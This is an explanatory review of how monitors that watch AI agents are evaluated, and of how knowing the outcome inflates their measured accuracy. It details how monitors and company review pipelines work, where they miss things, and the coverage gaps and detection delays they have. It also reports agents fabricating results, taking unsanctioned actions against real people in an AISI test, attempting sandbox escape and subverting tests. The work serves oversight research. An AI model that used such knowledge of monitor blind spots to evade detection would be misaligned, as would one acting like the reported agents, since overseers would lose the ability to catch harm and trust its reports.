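# Hindsight in the evaluation of AI monitors: measuring what a monitor could have decided at the time

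## What a monitor can know while an AI agent is still running

An AI monitor is a program that watches an AI system at work and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. That system is often an agent, a large language model that uses software tools to take actions such as searching, editing files or sending messages, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the monitor's job as tracking the agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flagging anomalies, and then either halting the agent or passing the case to a person. Timing matters because some actions, such as a bank transfer or the deletion of a record, may be impossible to undo by the time anyone opens the log. Failure is also common. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level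 Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite failure rates from 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks, and a failing attempt can use a lot of time and computation before its result comes in.

Researchers mostly test monitors on recordings of finished runs. They establish whether each run went well or badly, then count how often the monitor's verdict agrees. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but a recording also contains facts that did not exist when the monitor would have had to act, such as how the task turned out, how many steps it took, and which step someone later blamed. A score that depends on such facts is a hindsight-dependent metric, and it can overstate how well the monitor would perform on a live run.

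### Runs, steps and prefixes

A run is one execution of a task by an agent, or one generated response, from start to end. Papers often call it a trajectory or a trace. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes each step as a pair made up of the action the agent took and the observation that came back. The prefix at step *t* is the task plus the first *t* pairs, which is everything that has happened so far. The outcome, success or failure, is known only at the end. When a monitor watches a single response, a step may be as small as one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word.

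*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs with safety labels, includes an excerpt from a run in which a user is comparing three hotels in Miami. The agent finds the address of the Fontainebleau Miami Beach, but its lookup for the Marriott South Beach returns a timeout error and an empty address. The agent then tells the user that it has found all the addresses and that the Marriott is at 161 Ocean Drive, right on the beach. A monitor that has seen the run only up to the error has seen nothing worse than a failed lookup, and the agent might still retry or admit that the address is missing. One step later, the monitor can compare the invented address with the empty result. Someone grading the finished run sees both steps from the start and can easily forget that the monitor did not.

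### What the monitor reads

The most obvious information available to a live monitor is the text and actions of the run so far. The monitor can read no more than this prefix, and designers sometimes have good reasons to show it much less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Before the agent carries out an action that could do real damage, a second model judges whether the user authorised it. This model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and removes tool outputs because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. Users on several plans now get this checker by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

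Token probabilities require little extra computation, because a language model already assigns a probability to every token it writes. An unusually low probability suggests that the model was unsure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on mathematics solutions written by a small model, Mistral-7B. It scored each reasoning step by its least probable token and compared that score with one from a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps. With false alarms allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, the separate grader caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the token probabilities caught about half.

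A monitor can also read internal activations, the arrays of numbers that a model computes to produce each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these arrays. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes had error rates comparable to those of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

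Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a fixed model's activations contain no information beyond what the model has read. The activations follow deterministically from that material, so an ideal reader of it could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, a probe may well find with one multiplication what a text classifier would need far more data to learn, but neither has access to steps that have not happened yet.

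### From a score to an alarm, and how to count alarms

At each step the monitor produces a score, with higher meaning more suspicious. The operator sets a threshold, and the first alarm comes at the first step whose score reaches it. Schirmer and colleagues state the rule formally: the alarm is on at step *t* if any step from 1 to *t* has crossed the threshold. (Their own scores measure safety, so in their version the alarm comes when the score falls too low.)

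Changing how readily a monitor flags actions, whether by moving its threshold or in some other way, reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic's checker works in two stages. The first is fast and tuned for caution, and would block 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set of 52 real cases. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, which lowers the needless blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. These rates are per action and cannot be compared directly with rates per run, because a run may contain dozens of actions.

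An invented example makes the per-run figures easier to hold on to. An agent completes 1,000 runs of ten steps each, and 100 of them fail. Afterwards an evaluator scores the monitor on the finished runs and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All runs | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Some papers call it power or the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs in which the monitor ever raises an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Precision depends on how common failure is. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and precision would drop to roughly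 15%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 90% of the original 1,000 runs.

The most common figure in this literature is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(bad > good) + ½ Pr(bad = good)

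Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a bad run and a good one. If the evaluator kept only whether each run was flagged, the bad run would outrank the good one in 90 × 855 = 76,950 pairs and tie with it in 12,600. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be (76,950 + 6,300) / 90,000 = 0.925.

That formula doesn't include a threshold, so the AUROC is convenient for comparing scores but inadequate for predicting how well a monitor will work for an operator. Gao tested one probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions in at least one of ten attempts.

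AUROC also changes over the course of a run, and the ranking of monitors can change with it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two predictors of failure in an agent doing difficult web searches, an outside model reading the prefix and the agent's own stated confidence. At the halfway point, the outside model scores 0.680 and the stated confidence scores 0.560, which is close to chance. At completion, the outside model scores 0.806 and the stated confidence 0.933. An evaluator with only the final scores would choose the stated confidence, even though it was the weaker predictor when half the run could still be saved.

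### What a decision may depend on

A live monitor's decision at step *t* may depend only on the prefix of the run up to *t*. If two runs match exactly up to step *t* and then diverge, the monitor must therefore behave the same way in both up to that step. Huang and colleagues replay a pair much like this, in which an agent tries to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. The two runs share their opening diagnosis. One then checks the network mode and fixes the fault, while the other calls a tool that does not exist, repeats its repairs and gives up at step 20. The monitor raises its first alarm in the failing run at step 13, after the runs diverge; an alarm during the shared diagnosis would also have flagged the successful run.

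An evaluator needs the outcomes of the runs under test to grade the monitor's alarms afterwards. The evaluator may also use outcomes from older, separate runs to train the monitor and set its threshold, as Huang and colleagues do. But the evaluator must not use the outcomes of the runs under test to choose the monitor's input, when it decides, its threshold or which runs to include.

An answer sheet is the clearest case of an input that leaks hindsight to a monitor. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Supplying the correct final answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean solutions left unflagged, from 0.637 to 0.796. They then took solutions with wrong answers and told the models that each solution's answer was correct. The models flagged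 these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, although the reasoning was the same. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from comparing final answers, which a monitor can't do while an agent is halfway through a new task and hasn't reached one.

The timing of a monitor's decision is easier to overlook than its input. The outside model in *Last Step Matters* reads only the prefix, which would be available during the run, but an operator could not have told it to decide "halfway" because nobody can locate that point until the run is over. An operator could tell it in advance to decide at step ten or at the two-thousandth token. Cutting a run at its first mistake is a more serious problem, because finding the mistake requires an annotation made with hindsight. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for instance, trains on the first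 critical error that the agent never corrects, which can be identified only from later steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps labelled as the first mistake.

If a threshold or any other part of a monitor is fitted to the test runs after their outcomes are known, it will suit those runs better than new ones. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains and tests its classifiers within the test data and accurately describes the result as a "diagnostic upper bound on separability". Quoting the result without that description will overstate how well a deployed monitor would perform.

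Evaluators nearly always drop some runs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that collapse into endless repetition, and excludes responses that hit the length limit but that its judge, another language model, could not classify. The exclusion is disclosed and understandable, but a live monitor would have had to deal with those responses too. Other exclusions, such as keeping only runs that lasted at least twenty steps, could distort the figures far more.

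*AgentForesight* (2026) avoids most of this by going through each recorded run one step at a time, showing the monitor only the prefix up to that step, and recording the earliest prefix that triggers an alarm.

### Whole-run classifiers and running maxima

Per-run scores can look alike in a results table even when one comes from a monitor that can run live and another from one that cannot. A whole-run classifier cannot run live, because it needs the complete run before it can return its one verdict. Averaging can create the same problem. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues test averages its score over every token of the input. This is harmless in their case, since the input is a user's prompt, which is complete before the model starts to answer. If a probe averages over an agent's run in the same way, its final score is not available until the last step. An engineer could compute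 the average so far at every step, but that is a different monitor with different alarms, and it needs its own test.

Whole-run classifiers are useful for reviewing finished runs. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents has reviewed tens of millions of runs after the fact, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand. But a classifier's score on finished runs should not be treated as a measure of how well it would perform in live use. In HINTBench, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 80.34 out of 100 on finished runs and 64.35 on prefixes, on a measure that averages performance over safe and unsafe runs. Part of that gap may come from the make-up of the two tests, since about three quarters of the finished runs were unsafe, compared with half of the prefixes.

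The highest step score in a run reaches the threshold exactly when at least one step score does, that is, exactly when the monitor raises an alarm at some point. A live monitor can track this maximum by comparing each new score with the highest so far and keeping the larger. As long as each step score uses only the run up to that step, a live monitor with the same threshold can attain the recall and false-alarm rate computed from the maximum.

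The maximum score doesn't show when the alarm came, since a run that jumps to 0.9 at step two has the same maximum as one that jumps to 0.9 at step ten. De Negri and colleagues tested the effect of this by keeping only the highest-scoring token of each response. The AUROC stayed the same, but almost every early warning disappeared. They also tried a rule that fires only when a response reaches its length limit of 4,096 tokens. Because every response stuck in repetition runs to that limit, the rule scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models they tested, but it never gave a warning in time.

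Deciding at every step also gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the models judged each solution step by step, and a single flagged step meant the whole solution was flagged. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 0.637 to 0.614, but the model most prone to false alarms flagged about 82% of the clean solutions. They warn that the two conditions differ in several ways at once, so the small gap does not measure how much live operation reduces accuracy. Sequential testing, a branch of statistics, provides alarm rules that limit this build-up of false alarms.

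The counts for the 1,000 runs could have come from either kind of score. A whole-run classifier would have produced all 135 flags only after the ten steps were over. If the monitor instead used the highest step score, it would have raised all 135 alarms during the runs, perhaps as early as step two or as late as step ten, when the failing runs had already failed. Later sections examine what the 90%, 5% and 67% figures would each mean for a live monitor.

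## Choosing between interrupting a run and reviewing it afterwards

Whether hindsight is a fault in a monitor's score depends on the monitor's job. It is a fault if the monitor has to stop a bank transfer, but for a monitor that reads yesterday's logs, a run's outcome is ordinary evidence. An evaluator therefore needs to settle the job before choosing a metric. There are four main jobs:

| Job | What the monitor may use | How long it can take |
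|---|---|---|
| Prevent a harmful action | The prefix and the action the agent is about to take | Until the action runs |
| Stop a wasteful run | The prefix | A few steps, each of which wastes a little more |
| Review finished runs for incidents | The whole run, its outcome and related runs | Minutes to weeks, depending on what harm could follow |
| Supply training labels | All of the above, plus correct answers and later annotations | Until the next round of training |

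A monitor can prevent harm by checking an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this while the company tests its models. When it detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier decides before the call has a result, so an evaluator who tests such a monitor on old logs has to hide the result from it.

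A late alarm matters less when the aim is to save money than when it is to prevent harm. If a doomed run would last 50 steps, an alarm at step 20 saves 30 steps, and an alarm at step 23 still saves 27. But if the agent deletes a customer's records at step 20, an alarm at step 21 comes too late to prevent the deletion.

Training labels aren't needed during the run, so annotators can use any information to produce them, including the correct answer. But if the labels will train a live monitor, the monitor's inputs must still be limited to the prefix (the part of the run that has happened so far).

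### The case for waiting until the run is over

Some harm is reversible, and Partnership on AI gives the example of work in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. If an agent's code stays in a sandbox until someone approves it, almost nothing is lost if the monitor reads only the finished work. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is a reason not to watch everything live.

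Other evidence appears only at the end, or only on a close reading. An agent that quits before issuing a refund has taken no wrong step, so the omission is visible only once the run has stopped. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously, and sometimes discovers that an agent reached a plausible result through a shortcut or misaligned data.

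A reviewer can also spend more computation on each run. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that a weak monitor judged a strong agent better when it had more computation to reason with. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its answers helped further. A reviewer's findings can also improve later runs. IT Brief UK reports that one case of misbehaviour led OpenAI to rewrite the instructions that had encouraged it, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

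The case for reviewing a run afterwards weakens when an agent can affect the outside world. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times, and some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates this behaviour to 25–28 July. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff terminated every run within an hour. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 such actions in 10 runs. The review was thorough, but it began only after the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

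### How companies test offline monitoring

Some AI companies review the work of agents their own staff use. A monitor model reads the agents' transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and people then examine those and decide how to respond. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring because the monitor reads the transcripts after the agents have acted.

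OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well either company's review works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and the company does not report how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but that sample may contain only obvious cases.

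GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. If a company monitors 95% of its output, 80% of attacks in that output reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the company catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 57% of attacks, provided that attacks are no more common in the output it doesn't monitor. As GovAI points out, the result also depends on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

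OpenAI leaves less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. Anthropic runs two offline monitors at various sampling rates, according to the blog rud.is (2026), which examined the company's August 2026 risk report.

Even a large review with a good monitor can miss incidents if some transcripts never reach the monitor. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search used to assemble those transcripts had missed some. In August 2026 the company came across the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

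GovAI also recommends reporting the time between an attack and its detection, which recall doesn't measure because it counts early and late detections alike. OpenAI says its more severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes, whereas Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to surface.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluation

Review can work only if the finished record contains evidence that a monitor can find. Guan and colleagues call this monitorability, which they define as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Their monitors read completed outputs, which may include the model's written reasoning, its actions and its final answer.

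They establish the correct verdicts in three ways. One is to set an impossible coding task, so that if the tests pass, the model must have subverted them. Another is to take mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution routes, keep the ones the model solved, and check whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the model's reasoning. The third is to run the same question with and without an added influence, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether the influence affected the answer. Each method relies on facts from after the run or from other runs, which is legitimate here because the aim is to learn what a monitor can extract from the finished text.

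A model may pick the hinted answer by chance, so the hint test has to estimate how many of these answers are due to the hint. In the paper's example, the model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. At least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71% of the hinted answers must therefore be due to the hint, and a monitor that flags this share gets the maximum recall score. The example assumes that the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the true share is 0.80 / 0.85 = 94%. The standard is therefore lenient, since a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score. The authors recommend using questions where the model would rarely pick the hinted answer by chance, which brings the minimum share closer to the true one.

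Guan and colleagues calculate their main score by multiplying recall by the share of clean outputs that the monitor does not flag. The monitor in the 1,000-run example would score 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Unlike precision, the score does not change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so it suits comparisons between models. But it does not reflect when the evidence appeared, and Guan and colleagues did not set their monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

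### Recall on faults the judge cannot see

Review scores can be wrong even when hindsight is legitimate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested language models as judges on 400 runs from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each case correctly, then a program altered one step in some runs and replayed them. The labels are therefore exact, with 100 clean runs and 300 that each contain a single fault of one of six types.

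Four of the fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, if the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, the customer gets the same message as in the clean run. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, received only the customer's request and this reply. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault.

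That looks like partial detection, but the judge had received exactly the same text for each faulty run as for the clean run it came from, and it flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

For all four types of fault, subtracting the judge's flag rate on matching clean runs from its flag rate on faulty runs gives zero. The clean runs have to match because the judge's flag rate depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of 50 clean runs in three other scenarios. Some faults could occur only where a refund was due, which is where the judge raised most of its false alarms. Subtracting its overall rate of 33 flags in 100 clean runs from a 76% flag rate on faulty runs would therefore overstate its detection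 by 43 points.

Guan and colleagues' score would not have exposed the problem either. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 faulty runs whose replies were unchanged and left 67% of all clean runs unflagged, so it would have scored 0.545 × 0.67 = 0.37, above the 0.25 expected from a coin toss. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software for running the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

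The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, though, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, precision could be from 55% to 100%.

This judge was also poor at checking the reply itself. It caught an invented promise of a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. One it missed was a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run.

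Artificial faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, and GovAI has the same concern about synthetic attacks. In a repeat of the test, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 runs that the program had cut short. Mohammadi then let a model handle 60 cases itself. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, and the model had stopped too early in all of them. The judge caught only 6 of the 13.

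### Predicting harm from an incomplete run

A monitor that has to prevent harm may have much less evidence than one that reviews a finished run. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 synthetic runs of five to ten steps. The runs come in pairs that share a task, with one staying ethical and the other leading to an unethical act. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes its criteria, revises the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how applicants would fit with particular staff. Each step is defensible, but together they make it easier to favour candidates chosen in advance. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the run will end.

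The benchmark uses F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839. Human annotators averaged 0.907, though only after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. Three safety classifiers of the kind companies use to filter prompts and responses scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

Half the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for a baseline F1 of 0.667. The smallest model in the test scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably flagged every run.

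The researchers also estimated how the models would perform if only 8% of runs were unethical, a figure taken from the rate of malicious user requests. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but would miss 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma would miss only 14%, but about 65% of its alarms would be false. None of the models they assessed met their standard of at least 70% precision and no more than 25% of unethical runs missed.

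*PreAct-Bench* cuts each run just before the harmful act so that the monitor doesn't see it, but choosing that point still takes hindsight. A live monitor would also have to judge every earlier step, and scores fell when the models were shown less of the run. A monitor that can block individual actions can sometimes wait until the agent proposes something openly harmful and stop it then. Early prediction matters most when the preparatory steps themselves do damage, or when no single action is bad enough to block.

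## Labels written after the outcome is known

To judge whether a monitor's alarms were right, an evaluator needs labels for the recorded runs. The easiest to produce is the outcome label, which is the verdict on the finished run copied to every prefix. An annotated onset marks the step at which the failure begins. A "decisive error" is a step whose correction would have saved the run. People and models usually assign these labels after seeing the whole run, and the three labels can differ greatly for the same run.

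Suppose an agent must total a company's sales from several regional spreadsheets. At step 3 it writes a script that treats every figure as dollars. At step 9 it reads in a note from the finance team that one region reports in euros. It runs the script anyway at step 10 and delivers a wrong total at step 12. Copying the outcome to every prefix marks all twelve as failing, including the first two, when the agent had done nothing wrong. The decisive error is step 3, because a script that converted the euros would have given the right total. An annotator looking for the onset could reasonably pick step 3 or step 10.

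### Outcome labels copied to every prefix

Outcome labels come from whatever grades the finished task, which may be software tests, a person, or a language model that compares the final answer with the correct one. Copying each run's label to all its prefixes requires no further grading and produces many labels. In the 1,000-run example, the 100 failing runs of ten steps would yield 1,000 prefixes labeled as failing. If each of those runs first went wrong at step 7, 600 of these prefixes would contain no mistake.

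The copied label is still a sound target for a forecast. If 40 of every 100 runs that begin with a given prefix go on to fail, the best possible score for that prefix is 0.4, and a monitor can learn this from enough copied labels. Huang and colleagues train their monitor on final outcomes alone, and it ranked risky prefixes better than four baseline methods on all four benchmarks. Their method can also limit the failing label to prefixes within a chosen number of steps of the end of a failed run. Widening this window produced earlier warnings, but it also applied the failing label to prefixes far from the failure. On two of the benchmarks, the monitor then caught fewer failing runs, though on one of these only at the longest windows. An evaluator makes an error by treating the copied label as a judgment of the prefix itself and counting a low score at step 2 as the monitor's mistake.

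*Last Step Matters* measured how well an agent's own signs of uncertainty predict the outcome at each stage of a run. The researchers tested five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of hard questions: 200 from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four more signals from its token probabilities. At eleven evenly spaced points in the run, they tested how well each signal predicted the final outcome, using only what was available by then.

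At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. None of the five signals averaged above 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 even at 90%. Tracking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Kimi K2.6 had the highest halfway average of any model, at 0.671. Predicting failure whenever halfway confidence was below 90 caught 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, close to the failure rate of about 62% across all runs.

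The proposed explanation is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and reported a confidence of 70, then 65. It switched to the Nobel clue, then combined the two, and its confidence fell to 55. The combined search led it to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. It finished with a confidence of 95, but its early scores were for searches it had dropped.

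Agents explicitly switched approach in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of the Chinese runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average on BrowseComp was 8.5 switches per run. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which caught only about three quarters of the switches that human annotators had marked. When an agent changes direction this often, a "failing" label at the halfway point describes an outcome that isn't settled yet, because the agent may not have started the search that will make it fail.

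To test the path-switching explanation, the researchers compared confidence just before the last switch with confidence five steps after it, for one model on BrowseComp. The AUROC rose from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones. This supports the explanation, though the later point is also closer to the end of the run, which could account for part of the rise. A live monitor could not use the result directly, because the last switch can't be identified until the run is over.

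The wording of the confidence question is another complication. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find useful information, not how likely the whole run was to succeed. In two other versions, it rated the chance that its current path would lead to the correct answer. Confidence showed the same late rise in both versions, although the tests covered only one model on two benchmarks.

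Early signals are more predictive in some other kinds of work. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, stated confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.781 for the three models tested. Explicit switches appeared in only half of those runs. A command can change or delete files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless web search.

For web research, the researchers recommend waiting until a run ends. Restarting a finished run when its final confidence was low gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect partway through, for a similar number of steps. But this result concerns the agent's own uncertainty, and a prefix of the run contains other information too. Halfway through, the outside model described earlier was already the better predictor.

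### Marking where the failure begins

An onset label marks the step where a fault begins, so the earlier steps of a failed run aren't counted as faulty. If the evaluator planted the fault, the onset is the step where it was planted, and the label doesn't depend on hindsight. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, planted loops, corrupted tool results and other faults in live runs, then checked when a monitor trained only on healthy runs raised its alarm.

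When a failure occurs naturally, a reader has to find its onset, and the onset they choose can leave a monitor little time to raise an alarm before the run ends. Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs with annotated onsets. Of the 771 failures, 61% ended within three steps of the labelled onset, and only 6.9% continued for nine steps or more. At a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures. An evaluator should check how many steps remain after the labelled onsets.

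For web agents, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* defines the onset as the first critical error that the agent never corrects. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labels the onset after reading the complete failed run twice. On the first pass it marks possible errors and notes whether the agent recovered from each. On the second it reviews them in order, rechecks the recoveries and selects the earliest error that was never corrected. An error counts as recovered only if a later step changes the strategy and makes real progress, so another failed attempt at the same repair doesn't count.

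In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years. It repeated the click, then cycled through the same few buttons, cancelled the form and started again until it reached the 30-step limit. The judge put the onset at step 8. If the agent had opened the list of years at step 10 and finished the task, every prefix would have counted as on track, including the one ending at step 8. That prefix is identical in both cases, but its label depends on what the agent does later. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that an uncorrected error does not prove the run could no longer have succeeded.

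Labels based on uncorrected errors improved training. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, predictors trained on copied outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of the successful runs, compared with about 28% for predictors trained on uncorrected errors. Copied outcomes mark more prefixes as failing, which pushes all the scores up, so some of this gap would probably disappear if each predictor had its own threshold.

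### Naming the decisive error

In work on debugging, researchers usually want to know which step caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a task called Who&When. Given the log of a failed run by several cooperating agents, a method has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The formal definition imagines correcting one step and letting the run continue from there:

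decisive step = the earliest step *i* such that the run would succeed if step *i* were corrected

More than one step may qualify. In the sales run, correcting step 10 would also have produced the right total, since the agent knew about the euros by then. Choosing the earliest qualifying step puts the label at step 3, before the agent had seen the note.

Experts assigned the Who&When labels by reading the failed logs and discussing them until they agreed. Annotators for later datasets also knew the outcome. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) annotators read complete histories along with the verdict on each run. For *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, annotators confirmed the final failure and then traced backward to the earliest mistake behind it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave its annotators details of the failure that the models under test did not receive. This is a sensible way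 to find a bug, but a live monitor scored against these labels has to identify the same step without knowing how the run ends.

Even with the complete log, models often misidentify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The best method in the original 2025 paper named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. By October 2026, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had raised step accuracy to 50.00% on the automatically generated logs and 32.76% on the longer hand-crafted ones. It traces how an error passes from one step to the next, picks up to four candidates, and asks a model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

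Newer models come close to this without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the step. The models were right on 43% to 52% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and on 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29 steps. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which case the best and worst models differ by about four logs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) plotted the errors of several methods built on a small model, and on the hand-crafted logs many of the predicted steps were more than 30 steps away from the labelled one.

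Some of these misses may be due to errors in the labels. The definition depends on what would have happened if a step had been corrected, and the experts who labelled Who&When judged this without rerunning anything. The annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026) tested it by replacing the blamed step with a corrected one and leaving everything before it unchanged. The paper takes the results as evidence that the step contributed to the failure, but warns that they do not show it was the only cause. Another reason for caution about the labels is Shen and colleagues' finding that the chance of success often did not drop at the labelled first mistake.

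Labellers also disagree about the step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators worked independently at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models as annotators for 1,496 failed runs. In 766 runs, about half, all the valid votes were for the same step. Another 384 had no majority and were passed to people.

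### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Psychologists have described two ways an outcome can distort a judgement about what came before it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people's trust in automation changes, cites the original work on both. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975, is the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely once it has happened. Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. Researchers have found outcome bias in judgements of medical decisions, gambles and football players' performance.

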